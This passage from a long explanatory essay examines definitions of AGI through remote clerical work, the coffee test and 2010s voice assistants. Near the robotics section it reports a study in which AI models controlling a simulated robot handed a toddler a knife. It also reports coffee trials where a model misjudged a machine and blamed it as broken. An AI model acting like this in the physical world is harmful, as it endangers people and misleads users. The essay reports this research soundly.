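Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, estimated that people could do about 34% of US job tasks remotely. The estimate relies on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks in nearly 1,000 occupations. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each task as remote or not, and a researcher checked a small random sample of the labels by hand. The five most important tasks could all be done remotely in only about 13% of occupations, and the top three in 18%.

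An earlier study of the same database by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of wages. They used survey answers to rule out jobs, such as those in which most workers said they worked outdoors every day. Epoch AI suggests that the results differ because the studies had different purposes. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs could continue during a pandemic, when people accepted substitutes such as a doctor's appointment by video.

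All of these shares are below half, whether one counts tasks, jobs or wages. A machine that did every remote task in the United States would therefore not do "most economically valuable work" if that phrase includes jobs like roofing and nursing. People who treat such a machine as an AGI under OpenAI's charter have to assume that the charter covers only work at a computer, a limit that is not in its text.

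Clerical work is a smaller category than non-physical work. Newman's examples of non-physical jobs include therapist, corporate lawyer, graphic designer, research scientist and chief executive, and he complains that nobody in AI has properly described what people do for a living. A machine might do all of a company's clerical work and still be unable to run the company or design its products. Epoch AI looked at remote work, which is also a wider category than clerical work. It calculated that fully automating remote work with AI would double US output, on the pessimistic assumption that remote work is a poor substitute for physical work, and would increase output more than tenfold if substitution were easier. Both figures assume enough computers to run the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 times today's remote workforce.

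### What the claim requires

If "any" means "every", the claim that an AGI could do any paid clerical task is refuted by a single task it cannot do. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, considers it too demanding to require that machines replace humans in all useful skills. In its example, a small group of restaurant customers insists on human waiters, so machines have not completely replaced waiters, but this hardly matters to the economy. Replacing "any" with "most" avoids this problem, but people then have to agree on what to count. The jobs that Dingel and Neiman classed as remote, for example, come closer to half of the total when measured by wages than by number of jobs.

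A job is also more than a set of separate tasks. An AI that answers calls and books meeting rooms does much of a receptionist's work, but somebody still has to sign for parcels. Employers can respond by reorganizing the work, for example by putting a delivery locker in the lobby. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, notes that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. A company might then need no receptionist, even though no machine could do a receptionist's whole job.

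The amount of training allowed matters just as much. With a big enough budget and a year, engineers can automate a great many office tasks one at a time, which would make the claim true of narrow AI. Ng allows training like that given to an employee, and Aschenbrenner thought a recruit was quite useful after a month. In early 2025, the experts Newman consulted broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers. They expected many practical tasks to need a machine that keeps learning from a few examples, as people do in a new job.

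AI Impacts separates AI that can reproduce a human's work at any cost from AI that can do so at a human's cost. A machine that needs $10 billion a year to do one person's work meets only the first standard. The comparison is harder when the machine's work is worse than a person's. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. If these machines are not human-level, AI could replace all workers without reaching human level. If they are, it is hard to say how much worse the work can be before a machine no longer counts, because buyers already prefer many machine-made products. The same problem arises with a customer-service program that writes duller letters than a person for a fraction of a cent.

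The answer also depends on which human the AGI is compared with. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Legg described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. A typical adult cannot prepare a company's tax return, but an experienced tax clerk can. A machine that meets Legg's definition might therefore need training before it could do the job. To pass Ng's test, a machine has to match the tax clerk by the end of the test.

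A testable version of the claim would specify all of these points. One possible version is that a single system, given the training a new employee gets and costing no more than one, can do nearly every desk task in an office about as well as a competent clerk.

### Reliability over a working day

An employer needs a clerk who can do the work repeatedly. Suppose a day consists of 20 tasks and a machine does each one correctly 95% of the time. If one error does not make another more or less likely, the chance of a day without errors is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of an error-free week of 100 tasks is less than 1%.

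| Success rate on each task | Day without errors (20 tasks) | Week without errors (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

To get nine error-free days out of ten, the machine would need to be correct about 99.5% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to people, and offices cope by checking important work and correcting mistakes in the rest. The machine's value to an employer depends on how its error rate compares with a clerk's, how serious its errors are and how easily someone can catch them.

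Real errors are correlated, partly because some tasks are harder than others. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of everyday office work, the best system succeeded on 68% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded on all three attempts at about 32% of the tasks. It did so on 50%, although it solved 84% at least once. An employer who knew which tasks the system often failed could give those to a person and trust the system more with the rest.

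Long tasks are harder to complete even at a constant error rate. At such a rate, a system that finishes ten-hour tasks half the time would finish three-hour tasks about 80% of the time. This is consistent with *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), which observed that the tasks AI systems complete at 80% success are much shorter than those they complete at 50%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that success declined more steeply than a constant rate would produce and attributed this to correlation between errors. But correlation by itself would tend to make error-free runs more common, because it concentrates the same number of errors in fewer runs. A more likely explanation is that the risk of error rises as the work goes on, for example because a system saves a wrong figure and then relies on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists how quickly errors build up over long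 periods of work as an open question.

### Does AGI imply clerical competence?

If AGI is defined as the ability to do paid work at a computer, then by definition it could do any paid clerical task. This is less obvious if AGI is defined by mental abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their standard as human-level AI and distinguish it from "economy-level" AI. They measure abilities that well-educated individuals often have, not the combined knowledge of all such people, and they leave out specialized know-how. A machine that fully met their standard might therefore lack the knowledge needed for a particular clerical task, such as filling in customs forms.

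Probably no single person could pass a vocational exam for every job on a long list, but MIRI suggested in 2013 that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each one. An AGI with an almost perfect memory, faster thinking and no need for sleep could presumably finish that training much sooner. On this argument, an AGI does not have to know every job already, as long as it can learn them.

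The argument is more convincing for clerical work than for MIRI's longer list. Employers routinely teach clerical jobs to ordinary adults in weeks or months, so a machine that could learn from instruction as well as an educated adult should be able to do nearly all of them. The argument fails for a machine that cannot retain anything new, however high its average score, because it would have to relearn the office's filing rules every day.

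Vocational exams would not settle the question. Davis points out that their designers wanted to distinguish between human beings, and so took for granted the basic features of intelligence that all candidates share. A bookkeeping exam, for example, does not test whether a candidate will remember what a manager said the day before. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman also considers the usual tests of human ability fundamentally unsuited to deciding whether AI can replace workers. The several days of real work that Ng proposes would reveal more than an exam.

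Some clerical tasks depend on who does them. A machine can draft a sworn statement and check it for errors, but it can't sign as the witness where the law requires a human. AI Impacts quotes a survey definition of high-level machine intelligence that excludes such cases, with jury service as the example. The exclusion is reasonable because a more intelligent machine would face the same legal obstacle. Customers' trust is harder to separate from ability. Clients who say they prefer a human adviser may value human contact, or they may have noticed that the machine makes mistakes. Only the first reason would justify excluding the task.

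### Does clerical competence imply AGI?

MIRI answers no if the competence comes from a collection of narrow programs like its hypothetical "Kludge AI". Nilsson had raised the same doubt in his 2008 slides. He listed successes in game playing, theorem proving, speech recognition and expert judgment, asked whether some combination of these skills would add up to human-level AI, and left the question open.

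*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that a collection of specialized modules can count as intelligent. It says that human experts, such as Kasparov in chess or surgeons, also rely on huge stores of patterns specific to their field. If we call that intelligence in people, we should be willing to call it intelligence in a system with millions of modules, such as one for diagnosing eye disease and another for reading legal documents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a similar possibility, "patchwork AGI", in which a network of AI systems can do something no member can do alone, such as a complete financial analysis. Customers might favor such a network because a cheap specialist is often good enough.

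The comparison with human experts leaves out how they became experts. Kasparov learned to play chess, write books and campaign in Russian politics without anyone having to redesign him for each. If engineers have to build every new specialist in a patchwork of specialist systems, the engineers supply the generality. But if the patchwork could notice a gap in its skills and train a new specialist to fill it, much as a person learns a new skill, its having many parts would be little reason to deny that it was general.

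If "any paid clerical task" means a fixed list of tasks, a large enough set of narrow programs could do them all. But the tasks in real offices keep changing, because governments issue new forms, suppliers change their software and managers invent new reports. A machine that could learn these tasks as they arrived, with the help an employee would get, would have much of what researchers mean by general intelligence.

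A machine that could do any paid clerical task might still lack parts of human intelligence, such as the creativity to do original research or the judgment to run a business. AI Impacts adds that equal economic value does not imply equal intelligence, because companies will pay more for some machines than for a worker, and in this sense even a microscope could be "super-human". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly objects that economic value is not a cognitive property, so a definition based on it mixes what a machine can do with the economics of using it.

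The clerical standard can also miss powerful machines. AI Impacts points out that a machine that at least equals people at every mental skill would, in practice, be far better than them at many. Some of the predicted effects of human-level AI could therefore arrive before any machine met the definition. An AI that designed new medicines but mishandled expense claims would fail the clerical standard, yet it could change the world more than a flawless office assistant.

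## Would a machine that made coffee in a stranger's kitchen count?

Definitions of AGI based on work at a computer leave out manual work. Some researchers have proposed broader tests, including some that require a machine to learn as a pupil or student does. In the best known, the coffee test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar home and work out how to make coffee.

### How a remark became a test

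In an interview in July 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever be able to enter a house it did not know and make coffee there. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post from a few days later, quotes a shorter version: "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". That version is too broad, since a vending machine can make coffee, and it omits the hard part, which is the unfamiliar house. According to Assembly's *What does the Woz want*, Wozniak later challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his own house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup.

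Researchers who met at the University of Tennessee in 2009 to plan a route to AGI turned the prediction into a test. In their write-up of the results, Adams, Goertzel and colleagues called it the Wozniak test and thought it demanding enough to serve as a Turing test for machines with bodies. MIRI quotes a shorter version by Goertzel and others, set in an average American house, under the name "coffee test". MIRI thought it was probably harder than the Turing test but easier than earning a degree or holding a range of jobs.

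The full version of the test begins at the front door. The householder has agreed to take part but has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of robotics. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

| Step | What the robot must do | Main abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive | Knock, explain itself, and respond sensibly if it has the wrong door or is unwelcome | Conversation, social judgment |
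| Reach the kitchen | Follow directions or gestures without hitting people, pets or furniture | Navigation, understanding gestures |
| Find what it needs | Recognize a coffee machine, coffee and a mug, perhaps inside cupboards | Vision, knowledge of how people arrange kitchens |
| Work the machine | Infer what the buttons do on a model it may never have used | Reasoning by analogy, learning by trial |
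| Make the coffee | Pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup | Hand control, physical prediction |
| Deal with problems | Notice mistakes and find substitutes for missing equipment | Causal reasoning |
| Serve it | Make the coffee to the householder's taste and take it to another room | Memory, planning |

Adams and colleagues give the example of a coffee pot with no lid. A drip pot still works without its lid but a percolator does not, so the robot has to understand roughly how each one makes coffee. Engineers had worked on most of the abilities this task requires, but separately and usually after someone had defined the problem for the machine, whereas in a stranger's kitchen the robot has to discover the problems itself.

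### What would passing prove?

Adams and colleagues thought the test would be extremely difficult to cheat. Builders could give the robot a database of every coffee machine ever sold, but programming the movements for every machine, container and worktop would cost too much. They argued that the only economical approach was to build a robot that could learn any similar household chore.

MIRI's history of self-driving cars gives a reason to doubt that it would. An AI researcher in the 1960s might well have thought that only an AGI could drive a car through traffic. Google instead mapped almost every road in the country in great detail before it built its car, a shortcut that few people would have foreseen. A similarly laborious approach may work for coffee. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who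 can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee by remote control to train humanoid robots. A company that bought enough of this labour in enough kitchens might produce a robot that could make coffee almost anywhere but do little else.

Testers could guard against this by changing the request once the robot was inside, for example by asking for tea or a boiled egg. A robot that had learned how kitchens work should still succeed, while one that could only make coffee would fail.

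Even a machine that passed the coffee test fairly would have shown only a small part of general intelligence. Adams and colleagues estimated that a ten-year-old who had practised for a week in various homes could make coffee in the vast majority of others, but that child could not run a payroll. The Foresight Institute notes that a housekeeper's job, one of the examples in Nilsson's employment test, includes everything in the coffee test and more.

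### Tests based on a student's life

Goertzel's robot college student test requires much longer effort than making coffee. MIRI quotes him as saying he would accept that researchers had created AGI when a robot could enrol in a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and get its degree. The robot would have to learn several subjects, remember them for years, meet deadlines and work with other students.

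MIRI expected earning a degree to be harder than making coffee, but language models have turned out to be better at coursework than at kitchen tasks. *The Lazy Student's Dream* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, with little human effort, completed 115 pieces of work from a semester-long engineering course at the University of Illinois. It scored 82%, a B, against a class average of 85%, and did worst on open-ended projects. Models have improved a lot since then. But people gave ChatGPT the assignments, and it took only one course, not a full degree.

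Goertzel's robot was supposed to learn by attending classes, but a language model has usually learned the contents of many textbooks before the first lecture. Its marks are therefore better evidence of what it already knows than of how well it learns. A university could correct for this by teaching material that did not exist when the model was trained.

Adams and colleagues proposed several easier tests based on child development. They arranged these on a map with two axes, one for the stages of thinking described by the psychologist Jean Piaget and one for the social learning emphasized by another psychologist, Lev Vygotsky:

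- In a preschool, real or virtual, a machine builds with blocks and answers questions about other people's beliefs. If Ben moves a ball while Sam is out of the room, where will Sam think it is?
- In a reading course for schoolchildren, it starts with picture books and eventually judges whether an author is fair.
- In story comprehension, it watches a film and retells it in words, or turns a written story into pictures.
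- In a range of video games that its developers have not seen, it learns each one from the screen, the sound and the score.
- In a real high-school class, it appears on a large screen as an animated figure and works through the same textbook as the other students.

Adams and colleagues would have accepted a machine without a body in most of these tests. In the high-school test, human assistants could recognize speech and gestures for the machine without the other students knowing. This would let researchers study academic learning before anyone had solved vision or movement. To discourage developers from bundling a separate program for each task, Adams and colleagues recommended a few dozen related tasks in a setting that nobody had chosen in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool.

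### Why household work lagged behind desk work

Moravec's paradox, which Scientific American dates to 1988, is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes a 1998 passage in which Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and improving computers to a rising flood. Arithmetic and memorization are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are mountain peaks. Moravec wrote that the flood had already driven out "human calculators and record clerks", and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

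Evolution made people good at skills that have long mattered for survival, so they hardly notice how much work it takes to recognize a cup and pick it up. Arithmetic feels hard because our ancestors had little need for it. Computers did not evolve this way, so how hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how hard it is to program.

Making coffee also requires physical precision. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, observe that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. Robots that mainly move around, such as delivery vehicles, already work commercially, while most that handle objects in homes do not. Training data is also scarce. Language models learned from the enormous amount of text online, but nobody had been recording the forces and finger movements involved in making breakfast. Flores spends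 his days pouring coffee because robotics companies have to collect much of that data themselves.

AI has progressed unevenly. Moravec ranked social interaction among the hardest human abilities for machines to match, yet language models can now pass for people in conversation, while robots still have trouble using cupboards.

### Robots of the 2010s

In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, to fold towels it had not seen before. The robot picked up a crumpled towel, turned it in front of its cameras until it found the corners, then folded it on a table. It succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels but took about 25 minutes per towel. This was an impressive result with unfamiliar objects for its time, but the robot worked at a prepared table and did only one job.

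J. Storrs Hall, one of Adams's co-authors, wrote in Foresight Institute's *AI* around that time that he doubted the PR2 or Mahru-Z, a Korean robot maid, could come close to passing the Wozniak test. He guessed that robots would become usable in about ten years and skillful in another ten.

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, tested robots on disaster work. In the 2015 finals, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. The winner, a South Korean robot called DRC-Hubo, finished in under 45 minutes, and many of its rivals fell over. Human operators guided the robots over a deliberately unreliable connection, so the results don't show what the robots could have done alone.

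RoboCup@Home, an annual contest that began in 2006, was closer to the coffee test. Robots in a mock apartment followed people, fetched objects and carried out spoken requests. The teams usually had time beforehand to map the apartment and train their robots to recognize the objects. In a stranger's house, the robot would have to map the rooms and learn to recognize the objects itself after it arrived.

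### Rehearsed demonstrations and unfamiliar homes

Several robots have made coffee. Live Science's *This video of a robot making coffee could signal a huge step* describes Figure 01, a humanoid robot that learned to put a pod into a machine and correct its own mistakes. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robot arm that prepares coffee in a busy kitchen. TechSpot reports that Memo, a wheeled robot from the company Sunday Robotics, filled and tamped the coffee holder of an espresso machine in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. These demonstrations cover the table's fifth step well and parts of the fourth and sixth. They do not show that a robot can go to a house it has never seen, find the coffee and work out how to use a different machine.

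The distinction matters because robots often learn a task from many examples in one place. Rivière and Denain call the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks "transfer", and regard it as the main bottleneck. They recommend assuming that a robot lacks it unless a demonstration explicitly shows it. They rated six household tasks in February 2026:

| Task | Rating | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
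| Cook simple meals | Early research | No robot had made a complete pasta dish or salad, or learned new recipes from a few examples |
| Water plants | Significant limits in the lab | Spills; no evidence with new plants |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | No robot did the whole job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in the lab | No robot removed and closed the bag |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | Commercial robots folded only uniform items |
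| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Robots often failed at the first try |

Robot demonstrations can improve quickly. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson thought home robots were 15 years away when he published a set of challenges that included opening a door with a round knob and using a key. Robots met the challenges within months, but a householder could not yet have relied on them. Rivière and Denain report that robots from Physical Intelligence, a company that attempted many of the tasks, succeeded about 52% of the time on average, after training on less than nine hours of data for most tasks. The robot that used a key was about five times slower than a person, and the company did not show it opening other locks.

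Remote control also complicates the question. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) describes a $30-an-hour service from the startup Tau Robotics that usually sends two robots, each operated by a person at a central location with some help from AI. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a few days later the company's founder shared a video of a robot making him a burger and cleaning up in one continuous take, shown at four times normal speed. The single take rules out editing between steps, but not a human operator. In the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, says that most humanoids people see either have remote operators or follow "very specific paths and chores".

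### Where robots stand in late 2026

The best evidence from unfamiliar homes comes from Physical Intelligence. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that controls a wheeled robot with arms, using camera images and commands in ordinary language. The company trained it on data from several kinds of robot, web data, verbal instructions and examples of chores divided into smaller steps. The robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, in sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. Rivière and Denain report that the model learned from about 104 homes and did nearly as well in new ones as a model trained in the test homes. A later version folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home.

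That is real transfer, and much closer to the coffee test than a rehearsed espresso. But moving to a new house may be easier than handling objects in unexpected conditions. Rivière and Denain point out that nobody had tested the robots on differences such as those between fresh and dried food, or between an almost empty and an almost full dishwasher. In January 2026 another company, Figure, released a four-minute video of its humanoid emptying and reloading a dishwasher in 61 separate actions (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*). Figure had not shown the robot doing this in other kitchens.

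Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes. *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports a 91% success rate in real homes that were new to the robot. That is high for a single task but not for a long chain of them. If making coffee took ten steps and a robot managed each one 91% of the time, it would complete all ten without a mistake only about 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰), so it would have to be good at correcting errors too.

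Robots do better where people control the surroundings. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (2026) describes a robot from the French startup Gobano Robotics that folded white towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours. It succeeded 99.5% of the time, at 68% of a human worker's output. It is far faster than the PR2, which took 25 minutes a towel, but it is built for one purpose. Physical Intelligence's more general robots succeeded 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts but only 75% on harder items such as jeans.

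General-purpose language models can control robots, although they were not designed for it. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave several of them control of a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. But a model that can discuss household chores may still do them unsafely. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The experiments were meant to provoke failures, so these rates do not show how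 often the models would fail in everyday use.

### The closest thing to an attempt

No robot appears to have publicly attempted the full coffee test. The closest experiment is *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, from December 2025, in which a blogger, philh, followed instructions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a London flat and sent it photographs of what was in front of him. This tested finding things and deciding what to do, but not walking or gripping.

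Claude had trouble finding the kitchen and mistook a saucepan for a kettle. It also mistook cocoa powder for the instant coffee, which was in the next jar, but asked for another photograph before going on. It told philh to light the back burner when the pan was at the front. He thought its main weakness was a reluctance to explore. It tried to make do with what it had seen, never asked for a wide view of the kitchen and never found the real kettle. With some help, the result was a drinkable cup of coffee.

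One reader used the experiment to estimate how long a task Claude could handle. By his count, Claude made three mistakes that it could not have recovered from alone. The task would take an experienced person about seven minutes, so that is one mistake every 2.3 minutes. If mistakes happen at a constant rate, the chance of none in *t* minutes is e^(−t/2.3), which falls to 50% at about 1.6 minutes and 5% at seven. One trial is very little data, and the reader's 95% range ran from 33 seconds to eight minutes.

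Other readers repeated the experiment in their own homes with different models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes, in a smaller and tidier apartment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took six minutes and made one arguable error, in a home where the kitchen was next to the entrance. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, both newer than philh's model, failed badly. One of them picked the wrong button on an espresso machine, and when the machine didn't start, it told the tester, who owned the machine, to report it to the owner as broken. Because the homes differed and each model had few trials, these results cannot be used to rank the models. They show that by 2026 some language models could handle most of the thinking in the coffee test, at least in an easy home and with a person doing the physical work.

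Forecasters expect the full test to take longer. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) cites a median expert prediction of 2034 for a robot that makes coffee without mistakes in three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home. Such forecasts have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

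### Does a body belong in the definition?

*From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) argues that a purely digital idea of intelligence is incomplete. In a physical setting, each action changes the world, so a machine has to predict what its actions will do and adjust when it is wrong. On this view, household work is a central test of general intelligence because it combines perception, prediction and action. The failures of the Claude models in a simulated house support part of this argument, since tests in text alone would have missed them. Supporters of a physical test can also object that researchers dropped physical ability from common definitions because of disappointing results in robotics, which is a poor reason for changing a word's meaning.

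The best argument against requiring a physical test is that people who are paralysed keep their general intelligence and can direct a helper around a kitchen. A robot might understand how to make coffee and still fail because of a weak gripper or a flat battery. Physical tests are also hard to compare. Adams and colleagues complained that nearly every project with a robot or virtual body had used a different, incompatible one. They knew the argument that intelligence can develop only in a body like ours, but thought researchers would make more progress by working on different abilities in parallel.

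In philh's flat, a machine did the thinking and a person did the physical work. Tau Robotics' cleaning service uses robots for the physical work, but people still do most of the thinking. Customers pay for the service, which suggests that robot bodies are already good enough for some chores when a person controls them. For those chores, the main thing missing is a machine that can control the body as well as the operator does.

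This favours a definition that requires a machine to act competently in physical surroundings but not to have its own body. Testers could let it direct a person, as philh did, or give it the same remote controls that human operators use. A machine that passed in many homes, and could also make tea or unblock a sink when asked, would have shown much of the adaptability that Wozniak thought robots would never have, but it would still have to learn clerical tasks such as payroll.

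## How close were the assistants of the 2010s?

Voice assistants used AI to do a few everyday clerical tasks, such as setting reminders, looking things up and sending messages. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 and Google introduced Google Assistant in 2016. All three could handle only the kinds of request that engineers had prepared for.

### From a spoken request to an action

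The three assistants worked in much the same way. *Recent Neural Methods on Slot Filling and Intent Classification* (2020), a survey, describes the usual design as a pipeline, in which each component works on the output of the one before. A request such as "Remind me to call Steve at 2pm today" would pass through the components in turn.

1. A speech recognizer turned the sound into text.
2. A classifier matched the text to one of a fixed list of "intents", the kinds of action the system could perform. Here the intent was to create a reminder.
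3. Another component filled the intent's "slots", the details that the action required. Here these were the task (call Steve) and the time (2pm today).
4. If a required slot was empty or ambiguous, the assistant asked a prepared question, such as which of two Steves the user meant. It also asked for confirmation before some actions, such as payments.
5. Ordinary software, which a programmer had written for that intent, created the reminder.
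6. A speech synthesizer read out a reply.

*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), an account of Alexa's design by Amazon engineers, compares an intent to a function in a computer program and slots to the values passed to it. Machine learning identified the intent and slot values in a user's sentence, and conventional software then carried out the request.

Amazon let outside developers add abilities, called skills. Kumar and colleagues' example is a horoscope skill with one intent, two slots (star sign and date) and four sample sentences. The developer also had to write the web service that supplied the horoscope. Amazon's software built two recognizers from the samples. One matched the sample sentences exactly, so those were sure to work, and the other made a statistical guess about wordings the developer had not listed. Amazon wanted training to take minutes instead of hours so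 that developers could fix problems quickly, and accepted that this might make the recognizers somewhat less accurate.

By November 2017 developers had released more than 25,000 skills for Alexa. It had become broad in the same way as MIRI's hypothetical "Kludge AI", since people had designed each skill separately. The skills were also isolated from one another, and the user could not reach any of Alexa's built-in functions until the running skill ended.

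Apple gave developers less freedom. Its guide for app designers, *Siri*, groups intents into domains, including calls, workouts, notes and reminders, media, messages and payments. Within these domains, Siri could handle many wordings of a request. For anything else, such as ordering a meal, developers could create a custom intent, but users had to say a set phrase exactly. Google advised developers in *Conversational Actions (Dialogflow)* that its equivalent worked best for "simple, quick, or hands-free use cases".

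### "Move my meeting and tell everyone why"

A manager might ask a secretary in passing to move a meeting. An assistant of the 2010s could have handled parts of this request. It could ask for the new time and, if it was unclear which meeting the manager meant, ask about that too. A secretary would also check when the other people were free and remember that one of them never takes meetings on Fridays.

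The request also contains two actions, and the classifier normally assigned one intent to each thing the user said. The assistant might therefore have moved the meeting and ignored the rest, or failed to match the request to any intent.

"Everyone" is harder to handle because it is not a name in the user's contacts. The names are in the calendar entry, so the messaging software needs information from the calendar software. The assistant could make that connection only if a programmer had already built it.

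The word "why" is harder still, because the reason might be in an email that arrived ten minutes earlier, or the manager might have mentioned it that morning. A messaging intent had a slot for the text of the message, which the user had to dictate. A secretary would find the reason, write the message, and perhaps word it more carefully for a client than for a colleague.

A developer who foresaw this request could have built an intent for it, with slots for the meeting, the new time and the reason. Users could do something similar with Apple's Shortcuts app, which runs several actions in response to one phrase. But somebody had to prepare each combination. An office with only 20 basic actions has 380 ordered pairs of different actions (20 × 19) and 6,840 sequences of three. A secretary can carry out most of these without anyone planning them in advance.

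Google's search engine had the same weakness. Davis reports in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence* that in May 2020 the search engine could name the largest US state by area and give the population of Alaska. It could not answer the combined question, which asked for the population of the largest state.

Alexa could ask where a taxi should go and check that "Portland" meant the city in Oregon, but Kumar and colleagues at Amazon acknowledged the limits of such a simple dialogue system. The design gave developers predictability, because an assistant that can perform only prepared actions will not improvise a message to a client.

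### An IQ test for search engines and Siri

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried to put machines and people on a single scale. Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, published these scores:

| Tested | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 18 | 97 | – |
| People aged 12 | 84.5 | – |
| People aged 6 | 55.5 | – |
| Google | 26.5 | 47.28 |
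| Duer, Baidu's assistant | – | 37.2 |
| Baidu's search engine | 23.5 | 32.92 |
| Microsoft's Bing | 13.5 | 31.98 |
| Xiaobing, Microsoft's chatbot | – | 24.48 |
| Siri | – | 23.94 |

These are not ordinary IQs, which compare a person with peers, but marks out of 100 on a test described by Liu and Shi (2015), in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*. It has 15 parts in four groups, and 20 psychologists set the weights:

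- Taking in a question as text, sound or a picture counts for 10%.
- General knowledge, translation and arithmetic count for 15%.
- "Innovation" counts for 65%. It includes analogies, making up a story from given words, and finding the next number after 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16.
- Expressing an answer in text, sound or pictures counts for 10%.

A search engine earned marks for a question only if its first result contained the correct answer within three minutes. In 2014 Google beat the six-year-olds at general knowledge (75 to 25), translation (100 to 0) and arithmetic (100 to 25). But all 50 search engines in the study scored zero on every part of "innovation", so none could have scored more than 35 overall. One question asked what place has many caged animals and many people looking at them. A child can answer that it is a zoo, but hardly anyone would write a page that answers the question in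 those words. The low scores therefore mostly reflect that search engines were built to find existing pages.

The human scores are also doubtful. *Quantitative Analysis* reports testing 150 people, 50 at each age. *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (Liu and Shi, 2015) gives the same three scores but describes the sample as three people. The results look more like those of three people, because every human score on every part is a multiple of 25. One person answering four questions would produce such scores, but averages over 50 people almost never would.

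The 2016 scores for Google (47.28) and Siri (23.94) are also impossible under the published rules and weights, which only allow multiples of a quarter of a point. Liu and colleagues must have changed the scoring or averaged several results. They also reused the human scores from 2014 instead of retesting people. The apparent eight-point gap between Google and a six-year-old therefore means very little. Even a sound version of the test would be a poor measure of the ability to do paid work, since a child who outscored Google could not have worked as a library assistant either.

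### Eight hundred questions a year

Loup Ventures, a venture capital firm, tested assistants on more practical requests. For Loup Ventures' *Annual Digital Assistant IQ Test*, the firm asked each assistant on a phone the same 800 questions in five categories:

- Local: finding a coffee shop close by
- Commerce: ordering paper towels
- Navigation: working out a bus journey across town
- Information: looking up a baseball team's opponent that evening
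- Command: setting a reminder, such as the one to call Steve

The testers recorded whether the assistant understood each question and whether it responded correctly. Digital Trends reported the results for the following year, when Loup left out Microsoft's assistant, Cortana.

| Assistant | Questions misunderstood, 2018 | Correct, 2018 | Correct, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 0 of 800 | 86% | 93% |
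| Siri | 11 of 800 | 79% | 83% |
| Alexa | 13 of 800 | 61% | 80% |
| Cortana | 19 of 800 | 52% | – |

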